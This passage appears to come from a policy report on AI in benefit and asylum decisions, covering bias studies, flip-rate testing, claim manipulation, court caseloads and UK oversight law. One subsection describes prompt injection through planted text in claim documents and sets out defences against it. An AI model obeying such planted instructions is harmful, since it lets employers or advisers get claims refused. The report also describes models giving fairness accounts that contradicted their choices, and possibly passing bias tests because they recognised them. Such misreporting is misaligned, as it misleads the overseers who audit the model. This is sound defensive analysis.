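A model that gives the care worker the same answer every time may still give a different answer to someone in the same circumstances with a foreign name. An agency that decides by form can reduce this risk by leaving nationality and race off the form. An agency can also delete names from a narrative account, but the wording still contains clues. The care worker writes that her father lives with her, that her sister used to sit with him at night and that she found "Dad" on the kitchen floor. Her household, job, idioms and spelling hint at her class and background, and if an interpreter had helped her, the text would show signs of translation.

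Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether clues to a user's identity in a conversation change a model's answers. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity they knew, and added the same questions to the end of each. The questions on US benefits gave every fact needed to decide eligibility. Two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified.

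The differences were systematic but small. In the charts for gender and ethnicity, the effects on yes-or-no answers are at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. Some people may have stated who they were in the conversation, in which case their writing style would not explain the whole effect.

### Lawful and unlawful sensitivity

Some personal details are supposed to change the result. An asylum claim depends on the danger in a particular country, so nationality is central to it. Gender often matters too. Rehaag had models classify a random sample of 600 Canadian decisions. Of the 555 refugee cases in the sample, 182 involved gender, sexual orientation or gender identity.

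A detail such as nationality may lawfully change a model's result if it changes a fact that the law requires the decision-maker to consider. If all of those facts stay the same, it is unlawful for the result to change. The same detail can lawfully affect one part of a claim but not another. A model should assess the risk of persecution differently for claimants from Sudan and Denmark, because conditions in the two countries differ, but it should not find the Sudanese claimant's account of an arrest less believable because of his nationality.

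A model can also be wrong to ignore a personal detail. If a woman says she will be forced into marriage, her gender is relevant to her claim, and a model should not treat the claim exactly as it would a man's. An agency therefore cannot just require that personal details never change a result. Someone who knows the law has to say which details should count for each question.

### Ten thousand pairs of immigrants

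Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a US immigration officer and choose which of two invented applicants to admit. They generated 10,000 pairs at random from nine attributes, including gender, country of origin, job and reason for applying. They compared the models' choices with those people made in an earlier US experiment with the same attributes.

A statistical model gave each attribute a coefficient, *b*, measured against a reference such as "never been to the U.S." If two applicants differ only in that attribute, then:

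*chance of choosing the first applicant = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−b)*

A coefficient of 0 gives 50%. The published coefficients imply these chances:

| First applicant, compared with an otherwise identical second | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a US job contract; the other will look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Once entered without authorisation; the other has never visited | 36% | 33% | 2% |
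| Is escaping persecution; the other is joining family | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Comes from Iraq; the other comes from India | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Is a man; the other is a woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Used an interpreter; the other spoke fluent English | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Is a doctor; the other is a janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% |

Unlike the models, people marked down applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. GPT-4 slightly favoured applicants from Iraq and Sudan over those from India. But both models gave far more weight than people did to a job contract, a profession and good English. These are unevenly spread between countries, so a model that gives nationality no weight can still mostly admit people from rich countries.

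GPT-4's penalty for unauthorised entry would be especially harmful in asylum work, since many refugees have no legal way to travel. If the effects are additive, GPT-4 would have about a 3% chance of choosing a person escaping persecution who had once entered without authorisation over someone joining family who had never visited. People would choose the first applicant about 41% of the time.

Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models, whose answers did not reliably match their choices. Both models favoured women, although GPT-3.5 answered that gender "should not influence immigration decisions". GPT-4 suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia but did not penalise them when choosing. GPT-3.5 praised applicants who used an interpreter for respecting the process. Mao and Zhao use this to explain why the models favoured interpreters over broken English, but their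 coefficients show that GPT-4 very slightly favoured broken English.

An agency should not rely on a model's account of its own fairness. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) proposes measuring this problem with a bias denial rate. Among the decisions that changed with gender, this is the share in which the model reported that gender had no influence.

The experiment gives little evidence about how models treat narrative accounts, because every applicant was described by a list of features. The model versions tested are also old, dating from November 2023 and April 2024. The models had to choose one person over another, whereas an asylum adjudicator decides whether one person meets a legal test. The comparison with human respondents is loose, because the sample question from the earlier experiment asked people whom they would "personally prefer" to see admitted.

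### Appeals for help with the rent

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 600 first-person appeals for money to cover rent, medical bills or education. Names signalled the writer's gender (man or woman) and race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian).

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants had smaller advantages. When models ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants slightly below white claimants and Black claimants equal to them. An agency that tested its model only on single claims would not know how the model ranks several claims together.

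Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 between claimants. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, nearly every model split the money equally, and the average gap between white claimants and each other group was $36. In a disguised version, the appeals also described different situations, which Lukk rotated so that no group had better stories overall. The average gap rose to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias. Part of the increase could be noise, because more varied appeals produce more varied awards, and the measure ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences don't cancel out. Even so, an obvious test of bias is probably too easy for models to pass.

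The stated cause of the hardship mattered much more than the name. People who lost their income through outside events received $469 more on average than people who made a choice such as quitting a job. Among people who lost their job or had a similar crisis because of drinking, those in treatment received $795 more than those who were not.

Whether this is lawful depends on the scheme. The reason someone left a job affects their eligibility for unemployment insurance, so a model should distinguish a layoff from a resignation. But if a rent scheme's only criteria are income and arrears, a model that penalised the care worker for quitting would be adding a criterion.

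### Criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether 65 details of a case, many of which should not affect a sentence, change the sentences that language models give. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or the judge's age, and asked 16 models for a sentence. They did not test a detail on crimes where it was legally relevant. For example, they left bribery out when testing the defendant's occupation, because taking a bribe often involves abusing a job.

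They used three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the detail does, averaged over all details with more weight for those tested on more cases.
- Bias is a change in a regular direction, such as longer sentences for men.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

A model can be biased against one group even when its errors are equally large for both. Suppose a man and a woman were each sentenced to 150 months, and a model gives him 100 months and her 200. The model is biased against the woman, but its error is 50 months in both cases.

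On average, the sentence changed in between 15% and 18% of cases (the paper gives both figures). This probably overstates unfairness, because a sentence counted in months can shift slightly for no particular reason. The stricter test for bias made 96 comparisons for each model, about five of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Of the 15 models tested at the least random setting, 14 had too many significant results for chance to be a likely explanation. Women generally received lighter sentences where gender mattered, and people registered in rural areas tended to receive heavier ones where household registration mattered. Earlier research had found the same rural penalty in Chinese courts, and an effect of the defendant's gender on jurors in a child sexual abuse case.

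Models whose sentences were closer to those the courts actually gave also tended to be more biased. A model trained on an agency's past decisions may therefore learn officials' prejudices along with their judgment. More random settings produced fewer significant biases, but probably only because the noise hid them.

Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were fairer. But they mostly tested small and mid-sized models without extended reasoning, so the finding may not apply to the best models of 2026. The models were also poor at sentencing, missing the real sentence by more than five years on average.

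Models do seem less impressed than people by some kinds of status. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave invented cases to five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the results with published experiments on people:

| Effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points for a victim's moral character (9-point scale) | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
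| Compensation owed by a prestigious company, relative to an ordinary one | 3 times | 1.6 to 3 times |
| Extra prison time for a doctor, relative to a receptionist | 8 months | 3 months less to 13 months more |
| Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence if the expert witness is from Ohio State instead of Yale (10-point scale) | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The expert's university influenced the models' judgments much less than people's, and the company's name had less influence on most models than on people. But four of the five models rated victims' characters more generously than people did. People rate a sexual-assault victim less favourably if the victim had at first consented to intimacy, whereas none of the models that rated both versions did.

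A smaller response to credentials would help a claimant whose medical letter comes from a village clinic instead of a famous hospital. Sympathy for victims is harder to assess, because it could help asylum claimants who describe abuse but would help less if they described the same events flatly or left them out from shame. But Liu's evidence is thin. Each effect rests on one story, which each model normally judged ten times, and Claude refused to answer several questions. Repeating one story measures how consistent a model's answers to it are, but not whether the model would react similarly to another story.

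### Dialect

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues found that a model could describe Black Americans favourably and still associate negative traits with people who write in African American English. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), the team gave models the same statement in standard American English and in African American English, then compared how likely each model was to attach particular adjectives to the speaker. Most models linked the African American English version with worse traits than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about race more favourable but left these associations in place. Kearney and colleagues note that the models in that research also tended to recommend harsher sentences for defendants who wrote in the dialect.

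Part of the problem may come from the training meant to make models helpful. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored African American English lower than equivalent mainstream English, and matched human preferences about 4% less accurately when judging African American English.

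Abdullah and Orji extended the 2024 method to Nigerian English. They put 260 statements into four varieties and measured which adjectives ten open-weight models attached to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models attached more negative adjectives to speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than to speakers of standard American English. They linked Pidgin speakers with "corrupt" and "lazy" as tenants and with "foreign" as neighbours. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige, drew fewer negative adjectives than standard American English, so the models were not reacting to Nigerian origin alone.

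The effects were small compared with the variation between statements, and only modestly larger than those from swapping a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue. Pidgin also made opposite words, such as "loud" and "quiet", both more likely, which looks more like confusion than clear prejudice. Abdullah and Orji measured associations, not decisions, so their results suggest where an agency should test but can't be used to estimate how many claimants would lose.

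Models can carry dialect bias into decisions too. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested seven dialects and found that every model disfavoured their speakers in both associations and decisions. The effect was stronger when models were told that someone spoke a dialect than when they were given text written in it. An official's note that a claimant "speaks Bavarian" might therefore do more harm than a letter the claimant wrote in Bavarian. Stated and implied identity can also have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open-weight models refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black, but almost none when the request was written in African American English.

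Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model saw texts in both dialects together than when it judged each text alone. Further training reduced the bias for some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons. The St. Louis test ranked households in pairs using coded answers. A homelessness service that did the same with people's own accounts could introduce this bias, because dialect would then enter every comparison.

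### Fluency and translation

Evidence on the effect of imperfect English is mixed. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), 34 open-weight models gave slightly worse answers to less fluent requests. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale. Word choice and how the request was organised mattered more than surface mistakes. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models reviewing academic papers gave nearly identical scores to versions rewritten in native and non-native English, though confident wording raised the scores.

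The task may explain the difference, since a model that judges a paper's content can ignore awkward grammar. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), models judged both the writing and the writer. Like Japanese readers, they marked non-native text down most on fluency. In a benefits claim, the danger is probably greatest in judgments of credibility, because a clumsy sentence can look evasive. A model may also give worse help to claimants with poor English, which may weaken their claims before anyone decides them.

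Models' answers can also change with the language of the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for advice about universities, travel and relocation in six languages. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese. The later models still scored the same places differently across languages. These were advice tasks for models from 2023 and 2024, but *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* cites other research in which models often gave different verdicts on matching texts across 25 languages.

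An asylum claimant who speaks through an interpreter has no control over how their words are translated. An agency could have two translators work on the same interview and compare the model's results for each version. If the results differ, the agency should check whether one translation lost a fact or whether the difference in style changed the result.

### A counterfactual test on the care worker's claim

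An agency can measure these effects on its own claims. The care worker's account begins:

> I did nights at the home for three years. In January they cut us from three carers to one on my floor, for 22 residents. In February a man fell while I was in another room, and I wrote to the manager about it twice.

A less fluent version with the same facts might begin:

> I work night in the home three year. January they cut, before three carer on my floor, now one, for 22 resident. February one man fall when I am in other room. I write to manager two time about this.

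A single claim is weak evidence, so suppose the agency prepares 200 claims from people who quit their jobs. It runs each claim once as written, once with only the name changed, and once with the original name and less fluent English. It submits each version separately so that the comparison isn't obvious. The agency should use several names for each group, because any one name may have associations unrelated to the group. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group.

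The basic measure is the flip rate:

*flip rate = pairs with different results ÷ all pairs*

A flip rate means little without a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. Simply rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. Most of what looked like a reaction to gender was a reaction to any change at all. The agency therefore needs a fourth version of each claim, reworded without changing its meaning, its fluency or the name. Invented results might look like this:

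| Change to the claim | Pay became refuse | Refuse became pay | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 6 | 6 | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |
| Foreign name | 8 | 6 | 14 ÷ 200 = 7% |
| Less fluent English | 22 | 4 | 26 ÷ 200 = 13% |

Giving the claimant a foreign name flips barely more decisions than the baseline, and the flips go in both directions. Less fluent English more than doubles the flip rate, and 22 of its 26 flips hurt the claimant. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 1,900 tests. On balance, 18 more of the 200 claimants (9%) lose their benefits when their English is less fluent.

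The direction of the flips matters as much as their rate. A model that flipped on only 5% of the 200 pairs would be seriously unfair if all ten flips were refusals of people with foreign names. The test also cannot rule out bias against people with such names. With 200 pairs, the observed disadvantage of one percentage point is compatible with a true one of nearly five, which would affect thousands of people in a large scheme. Smaller changes also don't show up in a yes-or-no result. As Yang and colleagues point out, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 produces no flip, but a similar fall could decide a closer case.

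The agency should check that both versions contain the same facts before blaming the model for the 22 refusals. If a less fluent claim no longer makes clear that its writer asked for different hours, refusing it could be reasonable because evidence is missing, and the remedy would be a follow-up question or an interpreter. If the facts are all there, the model is treating claimants worse because of their English.

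Invented pairs also let an agency test groups that are rare in its records. The UK's asylum pilots, for example, could not test for differences between most groups of claimants.

### Turning the account back into fields

Name swaps now have little effect on many models. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on invented decisions in ten areas such as lending, insurance and criminal justice. Changing names or other signs of identity flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, compared with roughly 5% for trivial changes of wording. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8%, and presenting the same facts more positively or negatively flipped 5.0%. Each model saw only about 100 name swaps, so a model with no flips, such as Claude Opus 4.6, could still have a true rate of about 3%. The ten areas did not include public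 benefits or asylum.

Basu and Chakraborty reduced the flips by splitting the decision in two. The model first extracted a fixed list of facts from the text, and ordinary software then applied a written scoring rule to them. The median reduction across nine models was 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently.

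For a benefits agency, this method means going back to a form, which the model fills in. It would suit the earnings requirement, where only a few facts count. For "good cause", it would hide the care worker's accent and spelling from the decider, but it would also drop her two letters unless the form had a field for them. Basu and Chakraborty accept that fixed rules cannot handle cases their designers did not foresee.

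An agency could instead use the fields as a check. It would decide the claim from the full account, decide it again from the extracted facts alone, and send the claim to an adjudicator if the results differed. The adjudicator could see whether a relevant fact in the account was missing from the fields, or whether the model had been influenced by who seemed to be writing.

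## How claimants and others can sway the result

The care worker cannot easily keep her background out of her account, but she can change how she tells it, and a friend, a paid adviser or a chatbot can change it too. Her former employer can do the same with its reply. Some of these changes help an agency reach the right decision, and others are fraud.

### Four routes

| Route | In the care worker's claim | What the agency receives |
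|---|---|---|
| Honest help | A chatbot puts her account in order and reminds her to say when she asked for day shifts | More of the true facts |
| Coached or generated account | An adviser or chatbot adds a third letter to the manager, which she never wrote | False facts |
| Irrelevant framing | She adds that the whole town is furious about the home | The same facts, with pressure added |
| Prompt injection | Someone places text in an attached document so that the model treats it as an instruction | The same facts, but a model that may follow the wrong person |

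Each way of swaying the result needs a different response. Checking facts with the employer would expose the invented letter but not the hidden instruction. A ban on AI-written statements would mostly hurt people who need help telling the truth clearly.

### Where honest help goes wrong

Help with writing a claim can introduce a false statement that the claimant never intended. Suppose a care worker asks for day shifts and her manager answers, "maybe in the summer". A chatbot told to strengthen her claim might write, "My employer refused my request for day shifts." That would help her case, but it isn't what happened. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026), an opinion piece, raises this worry about private insurance. The same thing could happen in a benefit claim.

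Honest use of a language model can also damage a claimant's credibility. In *AA v SOSHD*, described by the barrister Lee (2026), a UK immigration tribunal had to consider how much weight to give a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which counts UK cases with suspected or confirmed AI-invented citations, reached its hundredth case in October. A claimant without a lawyer will find it hard to notice that a precedent does not exist.

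*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked AI to a surge in requests. Most involve ordinary users acting in good faith, but some people set out to deceive. In one case, people in Brazil tried to get temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates.

A chatbot writes up true and invented stories equally well, so an adjudicator cannot tell them apart by style. A statement's polish is now weak evidence of whether its facts are right.

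### What a detailed account used to show

A detailed, coherent account used to take effort, and inventing one took more effort than remembering one. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. It is informative because the people it favours can produce it with less effort than others can.

The best measurements of what happens when a sign of effort becomes easy to produce come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal and a price. Before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted completion.

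Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market as if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe that hypothetical market, not the effect LLMs have had so far. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), however, cites an experiment in which an older kind of writing assistance increased hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied.

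The comparison with benefits is also imperfect. Employers want able workers, and writing a good proposal takes some ability. An agency wants to know what happened to someone, and plenty of people with good claims write badly. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true. Before chatbots, 60% of the honest claimants and 10% of the dishonest ones write a detailed account. Afterwards, 95% of both groups do:

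| | Detailed accounts | Share true | Brief accounts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 540 true, 10 false | 98% | 360 true, 90 false | 80% |
| After | 855 true, 95 false | 90% | 45 true, 5 false | 90% |

In this invented example, detail is no longer evidence of honesty, because a detailed claim is now 90% likely to be true, the same as any claim was to begin with. That is a loss to an adjudicator who has nothing else to go on. But treating detail as evidence also cast doubt on 360 honest people because they wrote little. It harmed the second carer, whose whole account was one line about her dad.

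AI help with writing may make decisions fairer, even as it makes lies harder to spot. Vaccari cites research in which AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most. Claimants with money have long bought similar help from lawyers. A paper submitted to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, reports that the country has only about 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. It gives this shortage as a main reason people turn to AI.

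AI help can also make more work for honest claimants. In Vaccari's theoretical model, when weak applicants can imitate strong ones more easily, strong applicants have to produce more to stand out. This extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves them. For example, if every claim runs to four well-argued pages, a person with a good claim may feel obliged to send eight.

### More appeals, and longer ones

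Claimants already use AI to write filings for German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and charge claimants no fee. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) records 20,330 new cases in Hesse in 2025, up from 17,067 the year before. New cases in the first quarter of 2026 were 46% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. The court's president complains that filings written with AI are much longer and often fail to express what claimants want. Schmitz and colleagues mention filings in German social courts of over 4,000 pages.

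AI is probably not the only cause of the rise in cases. The president in Hesse also blames living costs and expects more cases from benefit reforms, and the 2025 total was still lower than in any year from 2016 to 2020. More cases have not always meant longer waits, either. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to AI, yet the court's average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8.

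The number of lawsuits that people file in US federal courts without a lawyer has nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, and one complaint in five contains AI-generated text, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

Whether these extra cases are a problem depends on how many are justified. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, points out that states make many processes hard to use, often deliberately, to ration demand. If so, the old caseload left out people with good cases. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports that about a third of completed lawsuits against German jobcentres in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Between a quarter and a third of formal objections also did, and the agency's own errors or omissions explained 51% of the successful objections.

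A court that counts only its own rulings will greatly underestimate how many claims have merit. In Hesse, claimants won at least partly in 16% of the lawsuits that ended in a ruling, but 78% of all lawsuits ended in other ways, including settlements and concessions by the agency.

None of these figures separates AI-written appeals from the rest. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves claimants' chances in the German courts, and their method cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused. Even if the success rate fell, more claimants could win. If 1,000 appeals succeed 33% of the time, the court corrects 330 decisions. If AI doubles the appeals to 2,000 and the rate drops to 20%, it corrects 400. Seventy more people get what they are owed, but the court has to read another 1,000 files.

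### Public anger and Chinese wage claims

The largest test of irrelevant framing concerns labour disputes. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues took 10,000 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2021, removed the judges' reasoning and rulings, and asked five models what the employer should pay. They then repeated the test with prompts that included figures unrelated to the case, drawn from 309,642 comments on Douyin, a Chinese video platform. For each of five topics, such as workers' income, the prompt gave the number of comments, the share that were negative and how much users had engaged with them.

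The researchers measured how far each award was from the real one:

*deviation = (model's award − court's award) ÷ court's award*

| Model | Average deviation without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |

All five models set awards too high from the start, and then set them even higher with the new prompt. The deviation rose in 42 of the 45 combinations of model and occupational group, so something in that prompt reliably pushed awards up.

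The anger in the comments may not have caused the increase in deviation, because the opinion figures replaced the legal context in the prompt and left the models with less law to work from. A cleaner test would keep the legal context in both versions of the prompt, adding the comment figures to one and equally irrelevant but neutral text to the other. A single occupational group can also skew the averages. For farui-plus, most of the increase comes from elementary occupations, where the deviation went from 37% to 1,568%. Across the other eight groups it rose only from 91% to 127%, and for service and sales workers it fell.

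These models are also small or old. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of newer models, a more positive or negative tone changed decisions roughly as often as trivial rewording did, so leading models may now be hard to sway with tone alone. Some open-weight models are still easy to sway with a story, as Tu and colleagues found with criminal cases.

Arguments may sway a model more than mood does. Coan and Surden found that standard counterarguments were enough to make the older models they tested reverse their answers. An adjudicator should change her mind when she hears a good argument, so a reversal is not a fault in itself. It would be worrying if a model changed its answer as readily for bad arguments as for good ones, or always sided with whoever spoke last. An employer with a lawyer could exploit that more easily than the care worker could.

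### How easily officials are swayed

People are easily swayed too. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite a laboratory experiment in which judges and students passed sentence after seeing an arbitrary number. The number affected their sentences at least as much as precedent did. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that strong public opinion can lead judges, particularly in lower courts, to rule more harshly. In the war-crimes appeal, a sympathetic defendant swayed US federal judges but not GPT-4o.

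An official's review of a model's work is not a fully independent judgment. Nielsen and colleagues warn that seeing any single answer, even a bad one, can anchor a person's thinking. If a persuasive letter leads the model to recommend payment, that recommendation may then sway an adjudicator who might have resisted the letter alone.

None of these experiments used real benefit or asylum claims, and none compared how officials and models judge a claim that a chatbot has embellished. An agency could run that comparison on old files by adding false details to some and rewording others without changing the facts.

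### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection can work because an LLM receives the agency's instructions and the claimant's documents as one stream of text and may not keep them apart. Unlike persuasion, it doesn't give the model a reason to decide one way. A person reading a document that contains an injection might see nothing unusual.

Nielsen and colleagues recount that Kevin Newsom, the US appeals judge who asked chatbots about "landscaping", listed manipulation by litigants among the risks of using them. People other than the claimant could also manipulate the result. An employer could plant an instruction to the model to get a claim refused, and a dishonest adviser could put one into every client's file without telling them. An innocent claimant could then be accused of fraud.

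The published results of the Colorado trial and the Home Office pilots give no success rate for such attacks, so the risk to real claims remains unmeasured. Rates from other settings would be a poor substitute, because success depends on the model, the prompt and what the system can do with the answer. An agency could measure its own risk on test files:

*added risk = share of results that change with a planted instruction − share that change with harmless extra text*

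Even a low success rate would matter in a mass scheme. If one adviser used the same instruction in 1,000 claims and it worked in 2% of them, it would change 20 decisions.

To limit the damage from instructions planted in documents, agencies can give the model only the text that a human reader would see, mark documents clearly as evidence, and use models trained to ignore instructions in them. They can also rerun a claim leaving out one attachment at a time, and look closely at any document that changes the result for no legal reason. These defences reduce the risk but do not remove it. The most dependable protection is to limit the model's power, so that a successful attack produces only a bad draft, not a payment or a refusal. Summaries also need protection, because a planted instruction could make the model leave out whatever hurts one side.

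### What agencies could rely on instead

If polished text becomes a weaker sign that a claim is true, agencies will want evidence that a chatbot cannot supply. Vaccari calls such evidence a "hard signal" and gives a supervised work trial as an example. He also cites research in which employers turned from written applications to work histories. For a benefits agency, the nearest equivalents are documents, interviews and follow-up questions.

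Documents help most when they come directly from the issuer. The Brazilian certificates show that a file uploaded by a claimant can be artificially generated, just as a letter can. If the agency contacts the hospital directly, the care worker has little to do but consent and wait. Many refugees, however, cannot safely ask the police who arrested them for papers, so strictly requiring documents would defeat some of the strongest claims.

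An interview lets an official ask about things the claimant has not prepared. But to attend one, the care worker would have to find someone to sit with her father, and an asylum claimant may have to describe torture again through an interpreter. Interviews also favour confident speakers, much as written applications favoured confident writers. An interview adds less if the decision-maker reads only a summary of it. Open Rights Group found that asylum claimants in the UK are not told when AI summarises their case.

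Follow-up questions are a cheaper way to check a claim, and specific ones are harder to answer falsely. The agency could ask the care worker who else was on shift when the man fell, then ask her employer the same question. She can answer in a minute, while someone who invented the fall has to guess. But a claimant can have a chatbot answer a written question, honest people forget dates, and anyone who misses the reply deadline may lose a good claim.

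Governments under pressure may turn to cruder measures, such as fees. taz reports that the justice ministers of the German states called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee. A fee is quick to introduce, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly deter poorer and more vulnerable people, may not stop determined abusers, and do nothing to shorten the filings that still arrive. Many countries also forbid charging people to apply for welfare. The German judges' association NRV (2026) accepts that long AI-written filings may make claimants wait longer, because courts must examine them carefully. It proposes an assisted online route into the courts, which would help people write without relying on a chatbot's guesses.

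An agency can limit the burden on claimants by checking only the facts that decide the case. The care worker's claim depends largely on whether she asked for day shifts before she resigned. If she can produce the message, or the manager confirms the conversation, it no longer matters who wrote her statement, and she doesn't need an interview to prove she is telling the truth.

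## What oversight would be needed

An agency that checks the few facts a claim depends on also has to check its own model. Someone must find out whether a summary left out the care worker's request for day shifts, or whether the model refuses people more often when their English is less fluent, and must have the power to take the model out of use. The UK's asylum tools are a good test of how far existing law requires an agency to do this.

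### The asylum tools under UK law

The UK has no general statute on AI, so critics of the Home Office's interview summaries and policy search have to rely on older law. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is a legal opinion by three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which the group published in March 2026. It is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, and the barristers had only public information. Their main points are these:

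| Legal duty | What it requires | Problem the barristers see |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable inquiry (the "Tameside duty") | An official must find out enough before deciding | The Home Office did not measure the search tool's errors and may not have considered alternatives |
| Considering everything relevant | The caseworker must weigh all the material evidence | A summary can filter out a fact that the caseworker then never reads |
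| Procedural fairness | People must have a fair chance to respond | Claimants do not know about the summary and cannot see it |
| Data protection | Personal data must be accurate, and people can see and correct it | The same |
| Public sector equality duty | A public body must consider the effects on groups such as women or ethnic minorities | The Home Office has not published its equality assessment |

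The barristers argue most firmly on fairness, saying it is probably unlawful to keep the summary from claimants, who are well placed to correct an account of their own words. They see no legal problem if a caseworker properly considers the whole transcript and uses the summary only as an aid, and they do not think caseworkers have so far let a machine make their judgments for them. Much of the case therefore depends on what caseworkers read, which outsiders cannot see.

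Some of the barristers' evidence is weaker than it looks. They write that the summaries are inaccurate 9% of the time, but in the pilot specialists removed the inaccurate ones before any caseworker used them. The Home Office did carry out an equality assessment for the pilots. Its refusal to publish the assessment makes it impossible to confirm that it met the equality duty, but does not show a breach.

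The UK's special rules on automated decisions offer claimants little help. They restrict significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. Because a caseworker decides every asylum claim, these rules would apply only if the caseworker's part became a formality.

In its *AI Playbook* of February 2025, the government also told departments to keep meaningful human control, choose the right tool for the job, be open with the public and test what they use. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole binds the Home Office directly, but they expect courts to refer to it when judging whether the department acted reasonably. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, but the general release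 of both tools came after it.

### What the Home Office has disclosed

Claimants can hardly challenge a summary they do not know exists. According to Illingworth, the minister Anna Turley wrote in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. An earlier reply to an information request explained that the summary is an additional aid and that the caseworker must still review the full transcript. This is a poor reason for not telling claimants. They or their lawyers can already get the transcript and recording of the interview, and the Home Office could send the summary with them.

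Central government departments must also publish entries on a public register describing the algorithms they use in decisions. The Home Office has one entry, for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. It told campaigners that development of the asylum tools began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered summarising tools, so it seems that tools of this kind can be registered.

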